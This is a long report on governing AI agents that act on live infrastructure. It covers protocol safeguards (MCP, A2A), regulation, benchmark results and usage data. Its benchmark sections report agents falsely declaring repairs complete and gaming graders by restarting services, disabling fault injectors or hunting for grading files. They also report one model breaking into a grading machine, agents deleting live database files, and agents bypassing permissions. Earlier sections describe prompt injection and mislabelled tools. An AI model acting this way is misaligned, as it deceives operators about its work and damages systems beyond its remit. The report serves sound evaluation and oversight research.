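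The pause in step 6 is probably the most useful safeguard here. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) example, a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" and waits. The client collects the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the final July release quotes a product head at the database company Supabase who was looking forward to using this before running a query that would delete data. But the question goes to whoever is using the client. In the shop's case that is the engineer, if anyone, and the engineer doesn't know that finance reads the old orders.

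The specification recommends passing a tool's error message back to the model so that it can correct the mistake and try again. This works well if the model has typed a date in the wrong format, but if a deletion fails because another program is using the table, the same advice could lead the agent to shut that program down. Servers must limit how often clients call their tools, and clients should set time limits, but neither rule determines when an agent should stop trying and alert someone.

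A client can cancel a request that is still running. MCP has no command for undoing one that has finished.

### What a "destructive" label obliges anyone to do

In the Model Context Protocol, the person who writes a server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. They cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. The protocol's maintainers explain in a March 2026 post that all four labels are hints.

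Server authors therefore don't have to label a tool "destructive", and a client that sees the label doesn't have to show a warning, ask for approval or refuse the call. The only firm requirement is that clients treat labels as untrustworthy unless they trust the server that supplied them, since a malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and then delete files. One of MCP's inventors asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it cannot trust, and the maintainers still consider this a problem for every new proposal.

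By default, the client should assume that a tool without labels can make destructive changes. However, many servers don't label their tools, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it, and none shows the labels in its approval prompts.

Labels also describe a tool, but the danger often depends on how someone uses it. A database server might offer one tool that runs any command, and that tool needs the same label whether the command counts today's orders or deletes all of them. A client that asks for confirmation every time would soon train people to click "yes". The shop could avoid this by offering separate tools for reading and deleting, a choice the protocol leaves to the shop.

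Tools that might look harmless separately can create further risks in combination. An agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out can leak the data if a stranger's text contains hidden instructions. In March, the maintainers had five open proposals for new labels, some of them meant to help clients spot this combination. The Model Context Protocol discussion group still lists how labels should affect human approval as an open question.

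The maintainers acknowledge these limits and recommend that anyone who needs a guarantee use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent cannot leave.

### Required, recommended and optional

Internet specifications use a few capitalised words with fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after considering the consequences. MAY marks something optional. In MCP, the safeguards that matter most to an operator divide as follows, using the tools page and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

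| Safeguard | Who carries it out | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls | Server | Required |
| Distrust labels from unknown servers | Client | Required |
| Accept only access tokens issued for this server | Server | Required, if it uses MCP's authorisation system |
| Use MCP's authorisation system | Both | Optional |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Host application | Recommended |
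| Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Client | Recommended |
| Set time limits and keep an audit log | Client | Recommended |
| Pause a call to ask the user something | Server | Optional |
| Undo a completed action | Nobody | Not covered |

Most of the requirements apply to servers, and most of the recommendations apply to the client side, where a person would approve or stop an action. This is because some hosts run overnight with nobody there, rather than in a chat window with a user watching, and a strict rule on human approval would make them impossible.

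The wording is less consistent than the table suggests. According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol specification, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page defines the word as a formal requirement only when it is in capitals. The tools page only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

Even a capitalised MUST has limited force, because no regulator checks compliance. The project runs a suite of conformance tests, and since 2026 a proposed change to the core standard cannot become final until the suite includes a matching test. Such a test can check that a server rejects a badly formed request, but it could hardly check whether a particular shop's database has the right access controls.

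### Permission when nobody is at the keyboard

MCP's authorisation system controls permission with *scopes*, which name what a token allows. The shop's server might define one scope for reading tables and another for deleting them. If the agent has only the read scope and tries to delete a table, the server refuses and should name the missing scope. A client working for a user should then normally ask for a new token that includes it. This design works well when a person sees the request and thinks about it.

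The 16 November 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". That person may not be there at night, and more and more callers are agents running on their own in the cloud. Existing servers often rely on pasted-in passwords or long-lived tokens, both of which give an agent broad access without anyone deciding on the individual action.

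The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol want a standard way for an agent to prove its identity and show on whose behalf it is acting. They made this a priority in the roadmap announced in August 2026, but the working group was still forming in November. They have since moved the next specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Even if that release solves the problem completely, the solution will have come 28 months after the first specification, compared with less than five months for the easier problem of how a user grants access to an application.

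A2A leaves similar questions open. It treats agents like ordinary business software, and Red Hat (2025) notes that an agent obtains its login for another agent through a process outside the protocol. When a task needs permission, the agent doing it can pause and report that it is waiting for authorisation. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can pause too, and so on until the request reaches a person.

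Suppose the shop's agent passes the disk fault to a database vendor's agent, which pauses for approval, and the engineer says yes. It is unclear whether that approval covers only this table, any table tonight, or every similar fault from now on. According to the current draft, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the decision. The draft does rule out some bad interpretations, such as assuming that a login obtained this way also authorises later messages. Whoever builds the agents or issues the login decides the rest.

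### Should a protocol leave operation to its users?

The maintainers of MCP can reasonably defend these gaps, because different operators need different rules and a single protocol has to serve both a hobbyist's calendar and a bank. In their March 2026 roadmap, they listed audit trails and company-wide login among the needs of large businesses, and said that most of the solutions should be optional extensions to keep the base protocol light. At the April roundtable, the Microsoft maintainer Caitie McCaffrey said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges." Similarly, the web's basic protocol can carry a request to delete a page, but each website decides who may delete it.

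A narrow protocol can also help operators add their own controls. Clare Liguori, the Amazon maintainer, values MCP because it gives a company one place to recognise and restrict an agent's actions. Google's separate gateway for checking its agents' actions works on the same principle. Putting detailed procedures into the protocol could make unproven methods compulsory, as happened with the Evans safety guard.

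This is a good argument for keeping procedures out of the protocol, but a weaker one for leaving out the information that procedures need. A company can already attach private fields to a tool, such as the name of the data's owner, but other companies' clients will ignore fields they don't recognize. To require the owner's approval across products from many vendors, operators need an agreed standard way to name the owner. The protocol could include that name and still let each company decide how to use it.

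Leaving operation to users also assumes that they know what they are now responsible for. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, the revision removed sessions, which had linked requests from the same client. A server that needs to remember something, such as a customer's shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back with each request. Unless the server checks who is sending the identifier, one customer might be able to change another's basket. The specification recommends this check on every call, but only in a note marked as guidance.

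Other groups have started to write down what users should do. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* in January 2026, 14 months after the protocol's first specification. Governments have been writing guidance too.

### What governments and regulators add

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that are mostly voluntary for private companies. In February 2026 it launched a programme for agents that covers how they connect, how they prove their identity and how to secure them (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes two early steps: a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and sessions to hear about problems in finance, health care and education. None of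 those sectors runs power grids or telephone networks. Both steps mostly collect information, and neither obliges an operator to do anything.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also advice, and it recommends agents only for low-risk tasks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian directorate and other agencies published further advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, make sure staff can still run the equipment by hand, and have a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions.

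Binding rules exist mainly in particular sectors, and most predate agents. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes standards for the grid, which US regulators can enforce with fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation. For the more important control systems, companies must give access only to people who need it, train those people, approve changes to software, keep logs and test their recovery plans. These rules cover a lot of what the shop lacks. But the requirements for training and background checks were written for people logging in. A company can train the engineer who supervises an agent, but it's not obvious whether one engineer supervising fifty agents would meet the purpose of the rule.

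In Britain, regulations in force since October 2022 require telecoms providers to control and monitor access to the most sensitive parts of their networks and to use competent staff. The regulations apply whether a person or a program makes a change to the network, but they contain little on how to supervise a program that makes its own decisions.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on operating AI in infrastructure. It requires logs, human oversight and trained supervisors for AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, electricity or water supply. These duties would almost certainly not apply to an agent that clears full disks for an online shop. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

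### Eight questions for an operator

The table compares a North American grid company, which has some of the strictest rules, with the shop. "Advice" includes the protocols' own recommendations.

| Question | Binding rule for important grid systems | Advice for operators generally | What the shop must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: who is acting? | Yes, for people | Make agents traceable | How to tell its agent from the engineer whose login it uses |
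| Permission: what may it do? | Yes, access according to need | Least privilege | Which tables the agent may change |
| Approval: who must agree? | Yes, for software changes | Let a person refuse | Which actions need approval, and from whom |
| Reversal: can someone undo it? | Yes, tested recovery plans | A safe fallback, in industrial plants | Whether the backup restores, and how fast |
| Stopping: when must it give up? | None specific to agents | Time limits; a way to interrupt | How many attempts are too many |
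| Logging: what record remains? | Yes, for security events | Keep an audit log | Whether to record the agent's reasons |
| Notification: who needs to know? | Authorities, after certain incidents | Little on telling affected colleagues beforehand | That finance reads the old orders |
| Staff training: who can take over? | Yes, for people with access | Keep manual skills, in industrial plants | Who could clear the disk without the agent |

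The shop has no binding rules written for agents on any of the eight questions. Data protection laws and contracts with card companies may require it to control access and keep some logs to protect customers' information, but these requirements would not stop an agent from deleting a table that only finance needs.

A "yes" in the grid column also means less than it may seem to, because the approval rule covers changes to the software on a control system. It would apply to an agent that installs an update, but not necessarily to one that uses the existing software to open the wrong circuit breaker. For actions like that, grid companies depend on the judgement of trained operators.

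### What developers disclose, and what experts agree on

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents and invited the developers to correct it. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Among the 13 agents with the most autonomy, they found only four whose developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model.

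The index measures what developers disclose, so it probably understates how much testing they do. Still, an operator cannot use unpublished results to set sensible limits for its agent. The index covers consumer chat and browser agents as well as business ones, and few of them were built to run live infrastructure.

The broadest attempt at a shared list of practices is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Five match questions in the table: least privilege, an identity that others can trace, records that auditors can check, a way to interrupt the agent, and human oversight. The other five cover testing before deployment, resistance to attack, stable behaviour in groups of agents,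 checks while an agent is running, and behaviour that people can understand. No principle is named for undoing an action, telling the people affected or training staff, although human oversight could include some of this.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the principles already have tools that work across products, while others, especially those for groups of agents working together, are still research problems. They say that governance of agents is only beginning to emerge, and they find that no single party can make agents reliable, because responsibility is spread across developers, cloud companies, open-source projects and the organisations that use agents.

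They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they want stronger incentives for developers to use them. This fits the economic argument that companies underinvest in preventing harm to others. But they considered AI incidents of every kind, including deliberate misuse, so their conclusion might not hold for agents on live infrastructure, where operators may still be learning which methods work.

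## Tests of agents on simulated infrastructure

Few developers publish safety tests of their agents, but researchers have built some that anyone can run. The researchers set up a working copy of an online service, break it on purpose, and give an agent monitoring data and commands much like those an engineer would use. No customers depend on the copy, so if a repair goes disastrously wrong, the researchers only have to build another.

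Only the traffic and the faults in the simulated infrastructure are artificial. Most copies run ordinary server software on Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, restarts and connects programs across a group of machines.

### One fault from injection to score

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 90 such problems. In one, the fault is a wrong port number in the settings of a small social network's user service. A port is the numbered entry point where a program receives requests, so the user service keeps running but requests sent to the wrong number never reach it.

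The test framework deploys a healthy social network, generates traffic, and then changes the port. In some runs it also adds noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Injected faults don't always take hold, because Kubernetes repairs some problems automatically. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a related test suite, therefore checks that the service is healthy before the injection and that the fault is present after it. It drops any case that still fails these checks after three corrections.

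The agent in SREGym has up to 30 minutes to read metrics, logs and records of individual requests, and to run commands that change the system. It must make two submissions, the first of which is a written diagnosis. A language model compares the diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, whether it described the fault correctly (including which port number was wrong), and whether it correctly judged how far the failure spread. These three topics count equally and the pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis that gets one topic entirely wrong scores at most 6/9 and fails. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, Clark and colleagues found that the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95.

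The agent uses its other submission to declare the repair finished. Ordinary programs then check that the fault is gone and that the service is healthy, for example by measuring how many user requests succeed. The framework never shows the agent whether its diagnosis was right.

Grading diagnosis and repair separately makes sense because agents can fix a fault without understanding it. Clark and colleagues found that repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time when the diagnosis was right, depending on the agent and the noise, and 22% to 62% of the time when it was wrong. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy. Others kept trying new explanations while the failure persisted, roughly as a good engineer would.

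### Scores since 2025

Two test suites from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, set the pattern. AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, covers everything from detecting an incident to repairing it, according to *RIVA* (2026). *AOI* (2026) counts 86 tasks in AIOpsLab, of which 32 test detection, 28 test locating the fault, 13 test finding the root cause, and only 13 require a repair. ITBench has 94 scenarios in site reliability, security compliance and cloud spending. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 13.8% of the reliability scenarios in ITBench's early results.

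Agents now do far better on problems like these. Clark and colleagues carried 34 problems over from AIOpsLab and ITBench into SREGym. The best agent, Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83.3% of them when there was no noise. The researchers credit its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. This score can't be compared directly with the 13.8% on ITBench, because the mix of problems and the grading differ, but agents have surely improved.

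Agents could also pass the older tests without making a real repair. Clark and colleagues point out that repeatedly restarting programs until the alert clears can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, even though the defect remains. In both older suites, an agent could also find the program injecting the fault and switch it off.

Agents did much worse on the 13 SREGym problems of types not found in older suites. Claude Code, a general coding agent, both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems but only 28.2% of the new types. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently returned errors. Neither Claude Code nor Stratus examined the disk in any of three runs, and both blamed the application's error handling.

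Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results, with newer models, in *Incident-Arena*. They ran ten agents 3,000 times in total on 20 faults in business software, including a Slack-like chat service. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 59%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54%. (The paper variously gives the pass rate of the best single configuration as 60%, 64.3% and 65%.) Longer reasoning helped very little. Across eight of the models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled.

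Better models score lower on the newer problems than Stratus did on the older ones because the faults are harder and Fu and colleagues require more before they count a repair as a success.

### Did the agent fix the fault?

A success rate often combines three measures: whether the agent fixed the fault, whether it damaged anything else, and whether it could repeat the result. An operator needs all three, and agents that do well on one can do badly on another.

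In Incident-Arena, fresh traffic keeps arriving for three minutes after the agent stops, and the service has to stay fast and accurate throughout. The graders also restart the affected service, or trigger the fault again, to see whether the repair lasts. Fu and colleagues checked every task by confirming that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

In 1,638 runs, agents made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the failures, the service had not recovered when the agent declared success, often because the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records. Nearly all the other failed runs failed a safety check, typically because the agent kept making changes after the correct repair. For example, some agents raised the limit on database connections to the right level and then raised it above the safe maximum.

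Agents also claim success too readily. In 595 runs on tasks with several faults, the agent made only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it declared the job complete. Fu and colleagues also built a test in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a single write, which succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The online shop should therefore not accept "disk fault cleared" from its agent without watching the disk for a while.

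### Did it damage anything else?

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the service worked, 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, and only 38.9% of the checks that they had cleaned up after themselves. The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks, so it is probably a poor guide to agents in general.

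One of those tasks recreates a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central register. Some agents corrected the mismatch but cut off another server in the process. Almost none of them removed the marker showing that the incident was still open, which could send the next engineer on duty looking for a fault that no longer exists.

An agent can do damage just by looking for a fault, so operators can't assume that "read-only" tasks are harmless. In another InfraBench task, an agent must recover a database whose latest changes exist only in a separate log. Opening the database before copying that log can destroy the log, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

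A useful way to measure the overall harm an agent does is to compare it with having no agent. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *SRE-Marathon* on three services, injecting about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at once. They compared how much user traffic failed or slowed down with each agent against an identical schedule of faults that nobody tried to repair. Four of the nine agents made things worse than doing nothing, by between a quarter and a half, when they used the Kimi K2.5 model, but the same four made things better when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each figure averages runs on only three services, so some of this may be luck.

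Two of these runs show how the choice of repair affects the score. In one, a checkout service received a faulty version at minute 62, while four other faults were active. The agent grouped the right alerts, identified the service and rolled it back at minute 65, and the service recovered by minute 70. An agent earns a third of a point each for linking a fault to its alerts, locating it and repairing it, in that order, so it earned the full point here. In the other run, Claude Code also identified the right service, but it tried two useless settings changes and a forbidden patch before trying a rollback. By then the test was about to remove the fault anyway, and the repair did not count.

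No agent repaired more than 2.3% of the faults while they were active, and a set of fixed rules with no language model repaired 2.4%. But Tian and colleagues deliberately overloaded the agents and used only two fairly cheap models, on a budget of under $8 a run, so the result doesn't show what the best agents can do under a normal workload.

In DBA-Bench, another test that Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. This may be the most relevant result for a database like the shop's.

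### Can it do the same again?

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing 20 in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To have a 95% chance of completing all 20, it would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, on each one. At 200 changes a day, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would fail about ten times a day.

Real agents fail more on some tasks than on others. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the Incident-Arena tasks in all 15 attempts and never passed four others. It is therefore more likely to pass a task several times in a row than its average pass rate suggests. If it had the same 59% chance on every task, it would pass a given task three times in a row 0.59³, or 21%, of the time. Fu and colleagues instead cube the pass rate for each task and average the results, which gives 41%. For five passes in a row, the figures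 are 7% and 33%.

An operator could respond to this unevenness by allowing an agent to do only the tasks it handles reliably, but identifying those tasks takes many runs. An agent that passes a task 15 times out of 15 could still have a failure rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

Some published scores count the best of several attempts, so they don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The top combination in InfraBench, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly, or 78%. It had at least one perfect result in three attempts on 10 of the 12 tasks, or 83%. Gao and colleagues warn against reading the higher figure as reliability without supervision. The best of three is a fair measure for writing a program, where the user can discard the bad versions, but on live infrastructure a bad attempt changes the system before the next one begins.

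### The capability-assurance gap

Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources published up to August 2026 and asked whether assurance, meaning the evidence and controls that make an agent's actions safe, increases with the authority operators give the agent. They concluded that there is a *capability-assurance gap*. The evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but becomes much weaker as agents get closer to changing a live system.

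Only 13 of the sources evaluated a complete agent doing operations work. Eight of those agents had read-only access. The other five could propose changes or make limited ones, and researchers tested four of these only in controlled settings. None of the 13 studies covered a whole sequence where an agent proposes a change, something independent checks it, the agent carries it out, and the operator can roll it back.

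Thirteen systems is a small sample, and the reviewers call the gap a qualitative judgement, not an estimate. Some of it may reflect what gets published, because companies often describe their agents only in engineering reports, or not at all. The review also closed before SRE-Marathon and Incident-Arena appeared. Those tests do examine what happens after an agent acts, but neither measures whether an operator could reverse a bad repair in time.

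To close the gap, Bilal and colleagues recommend testing agents in a fixed order:

| Step | What the agent does | What this can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Diagnoses recorded incidents | Whether it recognises the problem |
| Replay | Chooses its own queries and receives recorded answers | What it checks, what it skips, and whether it stops when evidence is missing |
| Sandbox | Changes an isolated copy | Whether the repair works and what else it breaks |
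| Controlled live trial | Makes limited changes to the real system, with rollback ready | How it copes with real users, colleagues and documents |

Past incidents make inexpensive tests, but they are easy to misuse. The same alert often recurs with nearly the same cause, so an agent can score well by repeating an answer it has already learned. Testers should therefore use only incidents that are later than anything the agent has learned from, and remove near-duplicates.

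The shop could use a replay to check whether its agent looks for the owner of the old orders before proposing to delete them. But a recording contains answers only to the queries that someone saved, and it doesn't change when the agent acts.

A sandbox removes both limits, and it is also the place to test rollback. Bilal and colleagues give an invented example in which an automatic rollback triggers on 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 harmless ones. The overall rollback rate of 50% is useless as a measure. The operator needs to know that the system reversed 90% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones.

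Only a live trial includes the finance team, and a two-week trial would probably end before the next quarterly report. The order is sensible because it finds the less harmful mistakes first, but the reviewers support it only with reasoning and cite no comparison showing that operators who follow it have fewer accidents.

### What the copies leave out

A sceptical operator could object that real trouble comes from things a simulation leaves out, such as unusual load, changes other people are making at the same time, and outdated documents.

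The objection is weakest for problems involving load. One SREGym problem sends 3,000 requests a second to a hotel booking service that times out each request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes requests time out, the retries add more load, and the overload continues after the original slowdown has ended. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, and it is hard to diagnose because nothing crashes. Clark and colleagues report that no agent identified both interacting causes in any problem of this type.

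Simulators capture simultaneous changes less well. SRE-Marathon includes overlapping faults, some introduced by new code that has passed the usual automatic tests. One agent scored 38.9 out of 100 in runs with five faults and 25.4 in runs with about 60, although Tian and colleagues note that the shorter, five-fault runs also differed in other ways. But scripted faults poorly represent the actions of a colleague who is repairing the same service and assumes that nobody else is working on it.

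The objection is mostly right about documents. Bilal and colleagues find that public tests rarely include stale documentation, failing tools or deliberately misleading data. Designers could easily add an old runbook to a test, but they can only add the errors they think of. A copy of the shop's systems would include the finance report only if its builders already knew about the report.

The best argument for testing on a copy is that it allows failures no one would permit on a live system. In InfraBench, one agent deleted the files of a running database and another wiped a server to force it to rejoin its group. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the designers forgot to explain how to submit the work, and Claude Opus 5 broke into the grading machine. Fu and colleagues also ran each fault 150 times, which would be unacceptable with real customers.

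That break-in also shows a weakness in the tests: agents sometimes try to get past the grader instead of fixing the fault. When Gao and colleagues reviewed the commands that agents ran in InfraBench, they flagged 27 as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to find or use the grading files. One agent downloaded the published solution twice. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one. An agent that deletes the wrong files on a copy could well do the same on the real system, but a pass justifies only giving the agent a harder test.

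The shop could run a small version of such a test itself by restoring last night's backup to a spare machine, filling the disk, and letting the agent clear the fault. Every team could then run its usual reports on that machine, including the quarterly ones.

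## Surveys and usage data on agents in production

Companies may not let agents do everything the agents can do in a test. Researchers have studied how much freedom agents get in practice by surveying the people who build or use them and by reading logs of the agents' work. Survey answers can be wrong or flattering. Logs are a more reliable record of what happened, but they rarely show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request.

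### Ten steps before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. It reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation.

Both percentages come from far fewer than 306 answers. Only 86 of the systems were in production or pilot use, and every question was optional, so 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation. With random samples of those sizes, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 56% to 79% and 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, however, because the researchers recruited at Berkeley events, through an online course on agents and on social networks. They describe the results as evidence of how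 practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The wording of the questions also limits what the answers show. The question about steps was how many "steps or cycles" an agent can carry out before it needs input from its user, so the answers give the longest run a system allows, not a typical one. For the question about evaluation, respondents ticked every method that gives them confidence in their system's output. Among them, 74% ticked some form of human checking and 52% ticked checking by another model. Human checks were the most common kind, but the answers don't show that most teams depend mainly on them.

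A low limit on steps is also weak protection, because the online shop's agent could read the logs, check the disk, list the tables and delete the old orders in four steps.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited the damage their agents could do by giving them a fixed sequence of tasks. Six gave their agents read-only access, including one whose agent writes up incidents for engineers but can't change the production system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

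### What usage logs measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure autonomy by the length of a turn, the time between the agent starting work and stopping. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

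Time is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead. In about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. This figure is an average for a product that allows much longer runs, whereas the ten steps in Pan and colleagues' survey came from a question about the maximum.

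Both Anthropic studies cover only that company's models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), an independent study by Stanford researchers, covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Its longest turns were similar to those in the Anthropic studies, with one in a thousand lasting more than 55 minutes. The developers are probably early adopters, however, and they may behave better when they know that others can read their logs.

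The two sources differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the Stanford data, it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The users and dates differ, so each result may be right for its sample. Still, an operator shouldn't count on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

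Counting only interruptions understates how much users supervise. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Responding after the turn is usually soon enough for unreleased code, but it would be too late for the shop's table.

### How much activity reaches live systems

None of these logs gives a direct count of actions on live infrastructure. The closest figures come from a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic used a model to classify the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions in the sample. That figure is an upper limit, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement by mistake.

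Some of these actions were clearly meant for real systems, including one group of actions that deployed bug fixes to production web applications. But Anthropic can't reliably tell real use from testing, and several of the riskiest groups looked like security exercises.

A rate of 0.8% is one action in 125. If every action carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a run of 100 would be

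1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. In reality such actions cluster, so many agents never take one and others take them often. The sample also counts actions, not agents, so it gives most weight to agents that make long series of small edits. The share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could be much higher than 0.8%.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the operator. Deleting the old orders is reversible if the shop can restore them from its backup, but a model that reads only the command and its context may lack that information.

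Agents seem to be moving towards operations work. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on deploying, configuring or monitoring software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026, though some of those sessions surely involved test systems. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol. Tools that change something outside the agent, as opposed to reading or analysing data, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. However, Stein measured use by downloads and had no data on actual calls. The study also leaves out private tools, which most companies would probably build for their own databases.

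### Why unsupervised runs were short

One explanation for the ten-step limits is that operators have learned how far they can trust their agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, deployed systems had tighter limits than prototypes and research systems, and the interviewed teams said they deliberately gave up some capability for more control.

That shows the limits were deliberate, but not that they came from experience. A team that had learned its limit from experience would have raised or lowered it after seeing results, and the survey did not cover such changes. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use, which would make it hard to tell whether a limit of ten steps was much safer than one of twenty.

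A newer survey gives another reason to doubt that developers have learned sensible limits on agents' autonomy. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Sensible limits should depend heavily on the kind of work, but differences between kinds of work explained only 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. The kind of work did matter a little, since 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing and 39% did so in security. The other 70% of the variation may partly reflect developers matching autonomy to the task in their own ways, so this result is suggestive at best.

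Operators might instead allow longer runs if they had better controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, one existing control, as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. The one team with a free-roaming agent also had a sandbox and thorough automatic tests. This fits well with the idea that better controls would lead to longer runs, though it is a single case.

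The agents may also not have been good enough for longer runs. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer in late 2025. The best model failed about 40% of them, and the researchers suggest that short runs reflect limits on capability. This was plausible for 2025 systems, but models have improved a lot since. Even then, capability was probably not the only constraint, because the longest Claude Code turns lengthened steadily and did not jump with each new model.

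All three explanations probably contain some truth, and lack of controls seems to have the best support for 2026. But that support comes mostly from what developers say they want, and people tend to ask for more features whatever the obstacle. A better test would give randomly chosen teams a reliable rollback and a clear log of their agent's actions. If those teams soon allowed longer runs than the others, the missing controls were the obstacle. If limits changed only after a team had reviewed its own agent's failures, the teams were learning from experience. If every team's limits rose soon after a better model came out, the obstacle was capability.

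### Why experienced users approve more

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. These experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, though the technology news site The Decoder called the rise in interruptions slight.

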